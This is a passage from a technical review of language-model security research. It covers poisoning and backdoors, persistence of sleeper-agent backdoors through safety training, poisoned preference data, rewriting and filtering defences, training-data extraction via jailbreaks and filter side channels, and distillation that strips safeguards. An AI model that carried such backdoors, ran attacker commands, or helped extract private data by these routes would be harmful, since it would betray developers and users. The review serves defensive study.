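If the number of poisoned samples stayed the same for Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens, the poison would be less than two millionths of one percent of the data. That is a long extrapolation, since Beam has almost 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned samples for a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.

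Their fine-tuning experiments bear more directly on refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and to comply when it was. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, behaved the same way. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

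However, the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, while the number of refusals always equaled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether extra refusal training, the obvious defense, could overwhelm the backdoor.

The share of poisoned examples matters for some kinds of poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned examples that make a model more favourable towards a chosen person, country or religion. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. One possible reason these attacks differ from backdoors is that clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts what the model has learned about the trigger. The rest of the data can counteract a general opinion.

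### What a content filter can catch

A safety filter screens for certain content, such as virology or abuse. Poisoned data only has to connect a trigger with a behaviour, and neither needs to involve that content. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter matched only biological terms, so it would not catch poisoned text about office printers.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models on data containing four kinds of poison and discussed which kinds a filter might detect. A toxicity filter could catch some of the documents meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, because they contain harmful answers. A filter for improbable text could catch the second kind, which contains gibberish. The other two kinds made a model reveal its prompt or prefer one product to another. Both used fluent, harmless English, and Zhang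 and colleagues expect them to get past most filters.

Few studies directly test safety filtering against poisoning, and none discussed here compares how well poison works on two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered out toxic or dangerous text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tests ordinary quality filters. The researchers replaced readers' comments in stored copies of web pages with poison and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. These filters use rules about length and repetition, a language detector and a classifier for writing quality.

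Only 5.5% of the poisoned pages passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant. The filters removed most of the poison mainly because they remove most web pages.

Without a direct test, a simple calculation gives some idea of what a safety filter could achieve. Suppose an attacker needs $n$ poisoned documents to reach the model, and a filter independently catches a share $r$ of them (its recall). The attacker then has to plant

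$$N = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

documents. If $n$ is 250, a filter with 50% recall raises the number to 500, one with 90% recall raises it tenfold to 2,500, and one with 99% recall raises it to 25,000. This is an inference from the result of Souly and colleagues. Nobody has measured it.

The weakest assumption is that each document passes the filter independently. One attacker's documents probably resemble each other, so a filter might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker can also test documents against published filters before planting them. This advantage may be small against quality filters, because when Graf and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise its poison using feedback from the filters, the poison's survival rate did not improve significantly. A filter that looks for specific content should be easier to avoid, because the attacker can leave that content out.

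The formula also implies that a filter can make the attack harder without recognising poison. At a survival rate of 5.5%, an attacker must plant about 18 times as many documents, even though the filters discarded clean pages at nearly the same rate. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, discarding data at random also gives some protection, but loses useful text.

Such an increase may not stop an attacker who can automate the work. Graf and colleagues also accounted for pages that accept no comments and for comments lost during text extraction. They estimate that about 0.13% of attempts would put poison into the corpus, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. They consider that feasible for automated commenting software.

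Filtering might still limit the damage after an attack succeeds. A backdoor that switches off refusals can only release what the model has learned, so it should be less useful in a model that never learned the dangerous subject. This benefit is plausible but untested, and filtering does not protect against backdoors that use ordinary abilities, such as running a program.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

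If a developer can't keep poison out, later training on clean data may not remove its effects. The best-known evidence comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2024 built backdoors into models they called "sleeper agents". According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the unwanted behaviour harder to find.

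Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data. An outsider who can only put text on the web has much less control. Zhang and colleagues tested this weaker attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on it, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. Three of their four kinds of poison still had a measurable effect after this training. The backdoor that made models output gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted when they reduced the poison to 0.001%.

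The exception was the backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. But they often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complex backdoor. If so, a more capable model might have kept it. The result may therefore not mean that safety training overwrites the behaviour it directly addresses, even though its examples include harmful requests but nothing about gibberish or product recommendations.

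Training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor without targeting it. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How quickly it fell depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

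Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did run the whole process. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent did so in at least one of 32 attempts.

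| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Trigger the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Safety training barely weakened the strongest backdoor, which succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. The preference data concerned harmful conversations, so it did not train the model to stop running the backdoor's command. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

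Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable for a widely used agent, which may encounter the trigger many times. But this gives higher figures than single-attempt success rates, so the two can't be compared directly.

The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents by the paper's figures, far more than the gibberish backdoor. With only 2,500 documents, the version with an inserted trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor.

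In these experiments, backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for poison that favoured one brand over another. In a 65-million-parameter model, the poison raised the preference for the chosen brand by 18.6 percentage points before instruction training and 7.4 points afterwards. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The two studies planted different behaviours and their model sizes barely overlap, so they don't show what would happen in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

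The clearest evidence that safety training can help comes from Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor that switched off refusals by poisoning a small part of the fine-tuning data. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. They then trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in all four. This time the safety training contained examples that contradicted the backdoor, because it rewarded harmless answers to harmful requests.

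### Poisoned preference data

Preference training needs many judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often get these from outside contractors, and a dishonest contractor can poison them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who marks harmful answers as better whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. If the attack works, adding the trigger to any harmful request makes the model answer it, so the attacker has a universal jailbreak without having to search for one.

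The attack has to corrupt both the reward model, which the developer trains to predict the annotators' choices, and the language model, which the developer then trains using the reward model's scores. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at identifying the safer answer fell from 75% to 44%, which means it scored the more harmful answer higher slightly more often than not. Without the trigger, it remained as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

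Passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, it took about 5% poisoned data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the second stage, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes itself, so the attacker can't give the language model harmful answers to imitate. Less poisoned data was enough when the model trained for longer or the attack covered a single topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr call the process surprisingly robust, even though their simulated developer used only one annotator per comparison. A second annotator could catch some of the false labels.

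A small amount of poisoned preference data can also revive a backdoor from an earlier stage. After clean preference training had apparently removed their fine-tuning backdoor, Sanderson and colleagues repeated the process with poison in both the fine-tuning and preference data. In their smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO comparisons gave the backdoor a 100% success rate. Without any poisoned comparisons, the success rate was 0% even when 4% of the refusal examples were poisoned.

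This alone doesn't prove that the old backdoor was still there, because poisoned DPO data was quite effective on its own, reaching 92.8% with 1.5% poison. The PPO results are stronger evidence. Poisoning the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, even at 5%, and the fine-tuning backdoor stopped working after clean PPO. But combining the two kinds of poisoning produced a working backdoor in the larger models. Clean preference training apparently deactivated the backdoor without erasing it.

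An extra round of clean training may make the backdoor harder to revive. When the researchers added a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the backdoor mostly did not return. Screening the preference data looks less promising. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a review of research on backdoors, reports that simple methods for detecting unusual data did not stop DPO poisoning.

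### Poison that makes a model refuse

Attackers can exploit refusal training because a model trained this way can already refuse, so poisoned data only has to link refusal to a new topic. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, added examples of refused questions about a chosen harmless subject, such as men, lawyers or a political party. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 72% of questions on the chosen subjects and Llama-2-7B refused 68%. With 12% poisoned, four older models refused roughly nine in ten questions on the chosen subjects, but only about 2% of questions on other topics.

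With 1% of its training data poisoned, a medical chatbot refused questions from patients of a targeted ethnic group, which created a gap of 23 percentage points between groups in the rate of helpful answers. In a system for selecting job applicants, a model that refused to summarise CVs from one university created a gap of 27 points.

A classifier that screens answers for harmful content won't stop this attack, since a polite refusal contains nothing harmful. The usual over-refusal tests would probably miss it too, because they consist mainly of harmless questions that sound dangerous. To detect it, a developer would have to compare refusal rates across ordinary subjects and groups of users, including those the attack targets. The attack may be harder in practice than these figures suggest, because Al Mamun and colleagues went through their training data 100 times, which gave the model many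 more chances to learn the poisoned examples than typical fine-tuning would.

### Rewriting data before training

If a filter can't tell which documents contain poison, a developer could rewrite all of them to try to break the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their method finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and gives them to a language model as a guide for rewriting. They used a model whose refusals had already been removed, presumably because a model that declines to handle harmful text can't clean it.

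The tests covered five types of backdoor on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the proposed method with simpler rewriting and with two defences that act later. The times are for training and testing one of the models against one attack.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Changing the training procedure (CROW) | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
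| Checking words as the model generates them (CleanGen) | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |

Rewriting with examples gave the best average protection and increased the total time by 38.5%. Applying it to an ordinary instruction dataset did not lower average scores on seven general tests. But nearly a third of the attacks still worked, even though the attackers had not adapted their poison to survive rewriting.

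The method also helped against poison without a trigger, which weakens refusals in general. After training on data in which 2% of the examples were malicious, the four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting the data reduced this to between 26% and 35%. Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 33.4% of the requests after training on the rewritten data, compared with 2.1% before the poisoning.

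Rewriting works best against poison that depends on exact wording. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it will also preserve poison that works through meaning. Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase poisoned web pages in the style of an encyclopaedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and a jailbreak trigger in 6.7%, but claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. By the earlier formula, an attacker would need about 15 times as many documents to offset the rewriting for the trigger, but only about 1.5 times as many for the brand claims.

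Draganov and colleagues found that their harmless-looking poison could survive all 11 defences they applied to the data, including paraphrasing every answer and filtering by an AI judge that had a full description of the attack. Most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which are much harder to defend against than a few bad documents in a large corpus. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

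For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before the computer carries them out, for example by confining the agent to a restricted environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. This kind of monitoring doesn't require knowing the trigger, because a backdoored agent still has to issue the command. Output classifiers should have the same advantage when a backdoor switches off refusals, since they assess the answer regardless of why the model gave it. But they can't detect harm that is spread over many answers, such as a slight preference for one company's products or a tendency to turn away one group of patients.

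## Recovering training data from models that refuse or filter

Extraction attackers try to recover private or copyrighted training text from a model. Such text appears much less often in ordinary use if the model is trained to refuse requests for it, or if a filter blocks answers that copy it. But neither measure removes the text from the weights, and researchers have recovered almost complete books from a model trained to refuse.

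### Memorisation and how to measure it

A model has memorised a piece of training text if training on it left the model giving that text an unusually high probability. A model can memorise text that nobody could extract in practice, because it writes one token at a time and the probability of a passage $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a prompt $p$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

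If each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, an attacker would see the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. If each has a probability of 0.5, that falls to about once in a quadrillion.

The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if it writes the next 50 (about 38 words) exactly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose the 50-token length by looking for accidental overlaps between the largest training datasets and news articles written after those datasets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

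A model may guess shorter passages correctly without having memorised them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It wrote the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore only successful guessing.

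Cooper and colleagues propose also running every extraction test on unseen text to set a threshold. If a researcher scores 999 unseen passages and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, a training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest unseen passage. For 50-token passages from books, the threshold probabilities for Llama 3.1 70B were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A passage can therefore count as memorised and still be far too improbable to extract by sampling.

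The comparison also shows that some tests don't measure memorisation. One published method searches for a short prompt that produces a given sentence, and treats success as evidence that the model memorised it. The method worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked just as well on a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses the same kind of control. It pairs tests on known training data with tests on held-out text, where any success must be a false positive.

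Exact matching can also miss copying, since one changed comma prevents a match. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found up to twice as many memorised passages when they also counted near copies. They warn that their definition of a near copy is imprecise, so they could have counted some passages wrongly.

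### Why ChatGPT looked private in 2023

The standard test for memorisation relies on the model continuing whatever text it receives. A base model does this, but a chatbot has learned to answer questions, so it may not reproduce a passage even if it has memorised it. A low score can therefore be due as much to how the model responds as to how little it has memorised.

Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this with the version of ChatGPT available in 2023. They first prompted nine open base models with random snippets of Wikipedia. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens these models wrote were in passages copied from their training data. ChatGPT copied almost nothing, and appeared about 50 times as private as any earlier model.

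The researchers then found a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce ordinary web text. Under this attack, it emitted training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks, and three times as often as the base model. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. As far as they knew, the attack worked on no other commercial model. The failure is still relevant because post-training had changed what ChatGPT tended to write but had not removed the memorised text.

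### Books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the model a short piece of a book's opening and no other text from the book, asked it to continue the passage word for word, and then kept asking for more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used Best-of-N, a jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until the model complies with one.

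Over tens of thousands of words, even a good copy contains small differences, so the team measured near-verbatim recall. A program first finds stretches of words that appear in both the book and the model's output, in the same order. It joins stretches separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. If $m$ is the number of matching words left and $|B|$ is the length of the book in words,

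$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}.$$

Suppose a model copies 300 words of a 10,000-word story, gets one word wrong, copies another 150, and much later copies 60 more. The first two passages merge into a single 450-word passage and the last is too short to count, so recall is 4.5%. The score probably understates copying, because it also leaves out passages the model reproduces out of order.

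The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts needed to start | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

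These scores can't be used to rank the models, because each row comes from a single run and the researchers chose different settings for each model to get as much text as they could. GPT-4.1's low score is also weak evidence of how much it had memorised, since the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The team could reveal other memorised passages by restarting from the first sentence of each chapter.

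The two models that complied at once also had safeguards. Partway through, Gemini's output filter began returning empty responses with a notice about copyrighted material, and the team had to adjust the settings and requests to continue. Claude refused to continue when the team asked for long responses, but not when it asked for shorter ones.

*Harry Potter* was an unusually easy target. The team tried 13 books, most of them chosen because an open model was known to have memorised them, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Even Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700 words, however. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. As a control, the team also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the opening.

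### Recall restored by fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can remove refusals. It can also bring back memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a plausible task for a writing assistant. In one experiment, they trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on summaries of books by 32 other authors. GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models copied passages of more than 460 words.

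Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning restores the models' access to text they memorised in pretraining, rather than teaching them the books.

The best evidence for this comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released it both with and without post-training. Coverage is the share of a book's words that fall within some match of at least five consecutive words. It reached 92.0% in the base model, which copied up to 2,680 consecutive words. In the post-trained version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had suppressed the books' text without erasing it from the model.

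The best-known result, that the commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, also uses coverage and is easy to misread. A. Feder Cooper, who worked on the commercial book-extraction study, later criticised the measure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Five-word matches are too short to rule out coincidence. The detailed summaries also gave the models names, events and distinctive words in the right order, so a model could rebuild a short phrase from the book without having memorised it. The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, so short matches had many chances to occur.

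A revised version of the paper by Liu and colleagues breaks the matches down by length, and the figures largely support this objection. In the tests on unfamiliar authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more, or a few per cent of a typical book. There were large exceptions, though. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of at least 50 words, which neither chance nor the summaries can explain.

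The revision also estimates how much coverage occurs by chance. Coverage averaged 11.1% when the researchers compared a book with answers written from summaries of an unrelated book. Because those summaries described a different book, this control doesn't measure how much coverage comes from information in the summaries. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on a book published after the model's training, so any coverage would have to come from chance or the summary.

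Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and thinks fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of hidden memorisation. The main disagreement is about what follows for copyright. Whether a model's weights have memorised a book, whether the text can be extracted as output, and whether that output could replace the book for a buyer are separate questions. The high-coverage results consist largely of scattered fragments, and someone would need a copy of the book both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that generating the text cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. The study of commercial models is stronger evidence that output could replace a book, since it recovered long continuous text from little more than a first sentence.

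### Extracting the data used for safety training

Post-training adds new text for a model to memorise. Developers put a lot of work into their examples of good answers, including refusals, and may not want competitors or attackers to see them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered such data from open-weight models. They use "alignment data" broadly to mean examples that teach safety, instruction following, mathematics or reasoning.

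One extraction method relies on the formatting markers that show where a user's message begins. These markers are normally used only in post-training. When researchers gave a model only the opening marker, it tended to write the kind of message that had followed the marker in training. Users control this formatting in open-weight models, but companies control it in closed models, so the attack does not directly apply to closed models.

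Barbero and colleagues took a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each in its public fine-tuning data. At first they compared wording. If $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn text $A$ into text $B$, their similarity is

$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(|A|, |B|)},$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the texts. By the usual standard, which requires a score above 0.9, the model had memorised almost nothing.

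The researchers then compared texts by meaning, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. One generated question had the same problem and correct answer as a training question but different wrong options. It scored 0.70 for wording and 0.99 for meaning. By a conservative estimate, matching by wording missed at least nine-tenths of what the researchers could extract. Meaning is the better measure here because someone who wants to train a model on the question doesn't care about the wrong options, though the exact characters would matter for a private key or a telephone number.

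Matches in meaning are also more likely to occur by chance. Two school algebra problems can be very similar simply because most such problems resemble each other, and the researchers chose their threshold of 0.95 by reading examples. The control that Cooper and colleagues recommend would help here too. Comparing the samples with similar questions the model had never seen would show how many matches occur only because the questions are typical.

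The extracted data was still useful for training. OLMo 2 7B trained on it scored higher on school mathematics than a model trained on the original data (78.5% against 73.8%) and about the same on several other tests, but it was worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). Training one model on another's answers may therefore pass on some of the other model's training data.

More surprisingly, the attack also recovered prompts from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This kind of training rewards good answers and does not train the model to predict the questions, so there is no obvious reason for the model to memorise them. The probability of some questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ before the training to $10^{-5}$ after it, and the researchers do not know why.

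Those questions were used to train reasoning, so the result doesn't show how easily refusal examples leak. If refusal examples leak in the same way, an attacker could learn which harmful requests a developer had trained the model to refuse, and look for ones the developer had missed.

### Removing text before training

A model cannot memorise text that is not in its training data, so developers such as Reflection AI scrub personal information from the corpus. However, the model can still memorise any address or password that the scrubber misses.

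Removing duplicates from the training data is easier and targets the text most at risk, because models are much more likely to memorise passages they see many times. But it can have little effect on the total amount of text memorised. Pythia, a family of open models, includes versions trained with and without duplicates. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each and counted the different 50-token passages copied from the training data.

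| Pythia model | With duplicates | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 811,384 | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 1,281,172 | 1,313,758 |

The models trained without duplicates copied slightly more. This is possibly because removing duplicates leaves less text, so training for the same number of tokens goes over the remaining text more times. Deduplication may still protect the passages repeated most often, but this count does not measure that.

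It also can't easily deal with famous books, which people quote, excerpt and discuss all over the web. Liu and colleagues found that the more ratings a book had on the book review site Goodreads, the more of it the models tended to reproduce, a strong correlation (rank correlation 0.70).

### Blocking copies in the output

A developer can leave training text in the model and block any answer that copies it. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that perfectly blocks exact copies, using a compact list of ten-token sequences from the training data. Before the model adds a token to its answer, the filter checks whether the token would complete a sequence on the list. If so, the model has to choose another.

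The filter greatly reduced copying, but near copies still got through. For example, a model can write nine tokens of a memorised passage, replace "and" with "&", and continue with the next nine. No ten-token sequence then matches the original, but a reader would still recognise the passage.

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar weakness. Its filter stopped it from reproducing a famous function from the video game *Quake*. When Ippolito and colleagues translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the function with French names, and the filter didn't block it. Even without a change to the prompt, Copilot's own spelling mistakes or changes to capital letters were sometimes enough to avoid a match. A filter that also blocked approximate matches would catch more of these copies, but it would block more original text too, and capable models can alter a passage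 in more ways than a developer can list.

A filter that blocks every exact copy of the training data can also reveal what that data contains. If the system produces a sequence, that sequence was not in the data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes a test for whether a given text was. The attacker repeats the text in the prompt until any capable model would continue the pattern. If the system still doesn't write the next word, the filter has almost certainly blocked it, which indicates that the text was in the training data.

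They used this idea to date Copilot's training data. With the filter on, they tested whether Copilot could reproduce code from a popular project. It could reproduce all the code they tested that was added after October 2021, but not all of the earlier code. GitHub therefore probably last collected its training data that month. Gemini's filter is more direct, according to Liu and colleagues, because it names the book when it blocks a passage.

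The same leak can also expose secrets, which is more harmful than naming a published novel. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter on GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data contained private cryptographic keys. Files of this type all begin with the same line, so the researchers started there, tested possible next tokens, kept those that the filter blocked, and repeated this until they had the whole key. They recovered about 90% of the keys they tried, using roughly 350,000 queries on average.

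This attack works even if the model never memorised the key, because the information comes from the filter's list. Output blocking is therefore better suited to published books than to private data. Deleting a password or key from the corpus before training is safer than adding it to the filter's list.

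## Copying a safeguarded model through its answers

Someone who wants to copy a model's abilities can send it many questions and train another model on the answers. Refusals and classifiers do little to stop this, because most of the useful questions are harmless. The copy may have none of the original's safeguards. In one experiment, open models got better at dangerous tasks by training on answers that a safeguarded model was allowed to give.

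### Recovering part of the weights

The most literal way to copy a model is to recover its parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover exact parameters from closed commercial language models, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

The method relies on linear algebra. Before a model chooses its next token, the last layer turns a list of $h$ activations, $x$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

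$$z = Wx,$$

where $W$ has $V$ rows and $h$ columns. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while $h$ was only 1,024 for ada. However varied the prompts are, the lists of scores all lie in a space with $h$ dimensions. An attacker who can obtain enough of these scores can count the dimensions, which gives $h$, and then work out $W$. The result is not quite unique. For any invertible matrix $G$, the product $(WG)(G^{-1}x)$ equals $Wx$, so the scores can't show whether the layer is $W$ or $WG$.

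Carlini and colleagues also found the hidden dimension $h$ of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. But one layer can't answer questions on its own, so the attack revealed more about the models' size than their abilities.

### Why most answers are available

Distillation copies what a model does and ignores its weights. The attacker collects questions $x_i$ and the model's answers $y_i$, then adjusts the copy's weights $\phi$ to make those answers as probable as possible:

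$$\max_\phi \sum_i \log P_\phi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The attacker chooses all the exchanges used to train the copy. If the questions are all about algebra and programming, the original's safeguards have nothing harmful to block, and the data contains no refusals for the copy to imitate. Anthropic's final classifier system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so an attacker whose questions resembled that traffic would lose about five answers in every 10,000.

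Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that distillers used to have Claude act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any customer might send such a prompt, but the distillers sent variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A safeguard that judges each exchange separately cannot detect that pattern.

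### A medical model copied from harmless exchanges

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested what happens to refusals when the copy learns only from harmless exchanges. They sent 48,000 medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They put the cost at about $12.

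They then gave harmful medical requests to Meditron, to Llama before fine-tuning, and to the copy. They wrote 50 of the requests by hand and had a model generate another 5,000. Meta's Llama Guard classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe.

| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 requests) | Unsafe responses (50 requests) | Unsafe responses (5,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron (the original) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
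| Llama before fine-tuning | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The copy gave the most unsafe responses in both tests, but the figures are inconsistent. If Meditron answered only 14% of the 50 requests, then at least 52% of its responses were refusals that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, so one of the two measures is unreliable. A separate breakdown of the 5,000 responses lists only 1,736 of the copy's as unsafe, or 34.7%, which would make it the safest of the three. That figure is probably the number of safe responses, mislabelled as unsafe. It matches the number that would be safe if 65.3% were unsafe, and the copy's unsafe responses add up to 3,263 when counted by type of harm.

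Jahan and Sun conclude that medical ability transferred to the copy, but their results are only weak evidence that much of it did. They measured how closely the copy's answers resembled Meditron's, not whether the answers were medically correct. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the copy scored 0.42, while Llama scored 0.50 before any fine-tuning. On another, the copy scored slightly higher than Llama (0.35 against 0.32).

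The study also can't show whether copying caused the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and the comparison with untuned Llama shows only that some part of the process made the model less safe. To test whether Meditron's answers mattered, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune Llama on a similar number of harmless medical answers from another source, such as doctors, and see whether it became just as unsafe. The versions they trained on smaller sets of answers don't separate the causes either, because those answers also came from Meditron. Even the version trained on about 1,000 answers gave unsafe responses to 68% of the 50 requests.

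The cause matters for defence. If ordinary fine-tuning removes the refusals, Meditron's developer could not prevent this by changing Meditron's answers. If the cause is the lack of refusals in the copied data, a copy trained on some of Meditron's refusals might stay safer, but an attacker could leave them out.

### Dangerous ability from permitted answers

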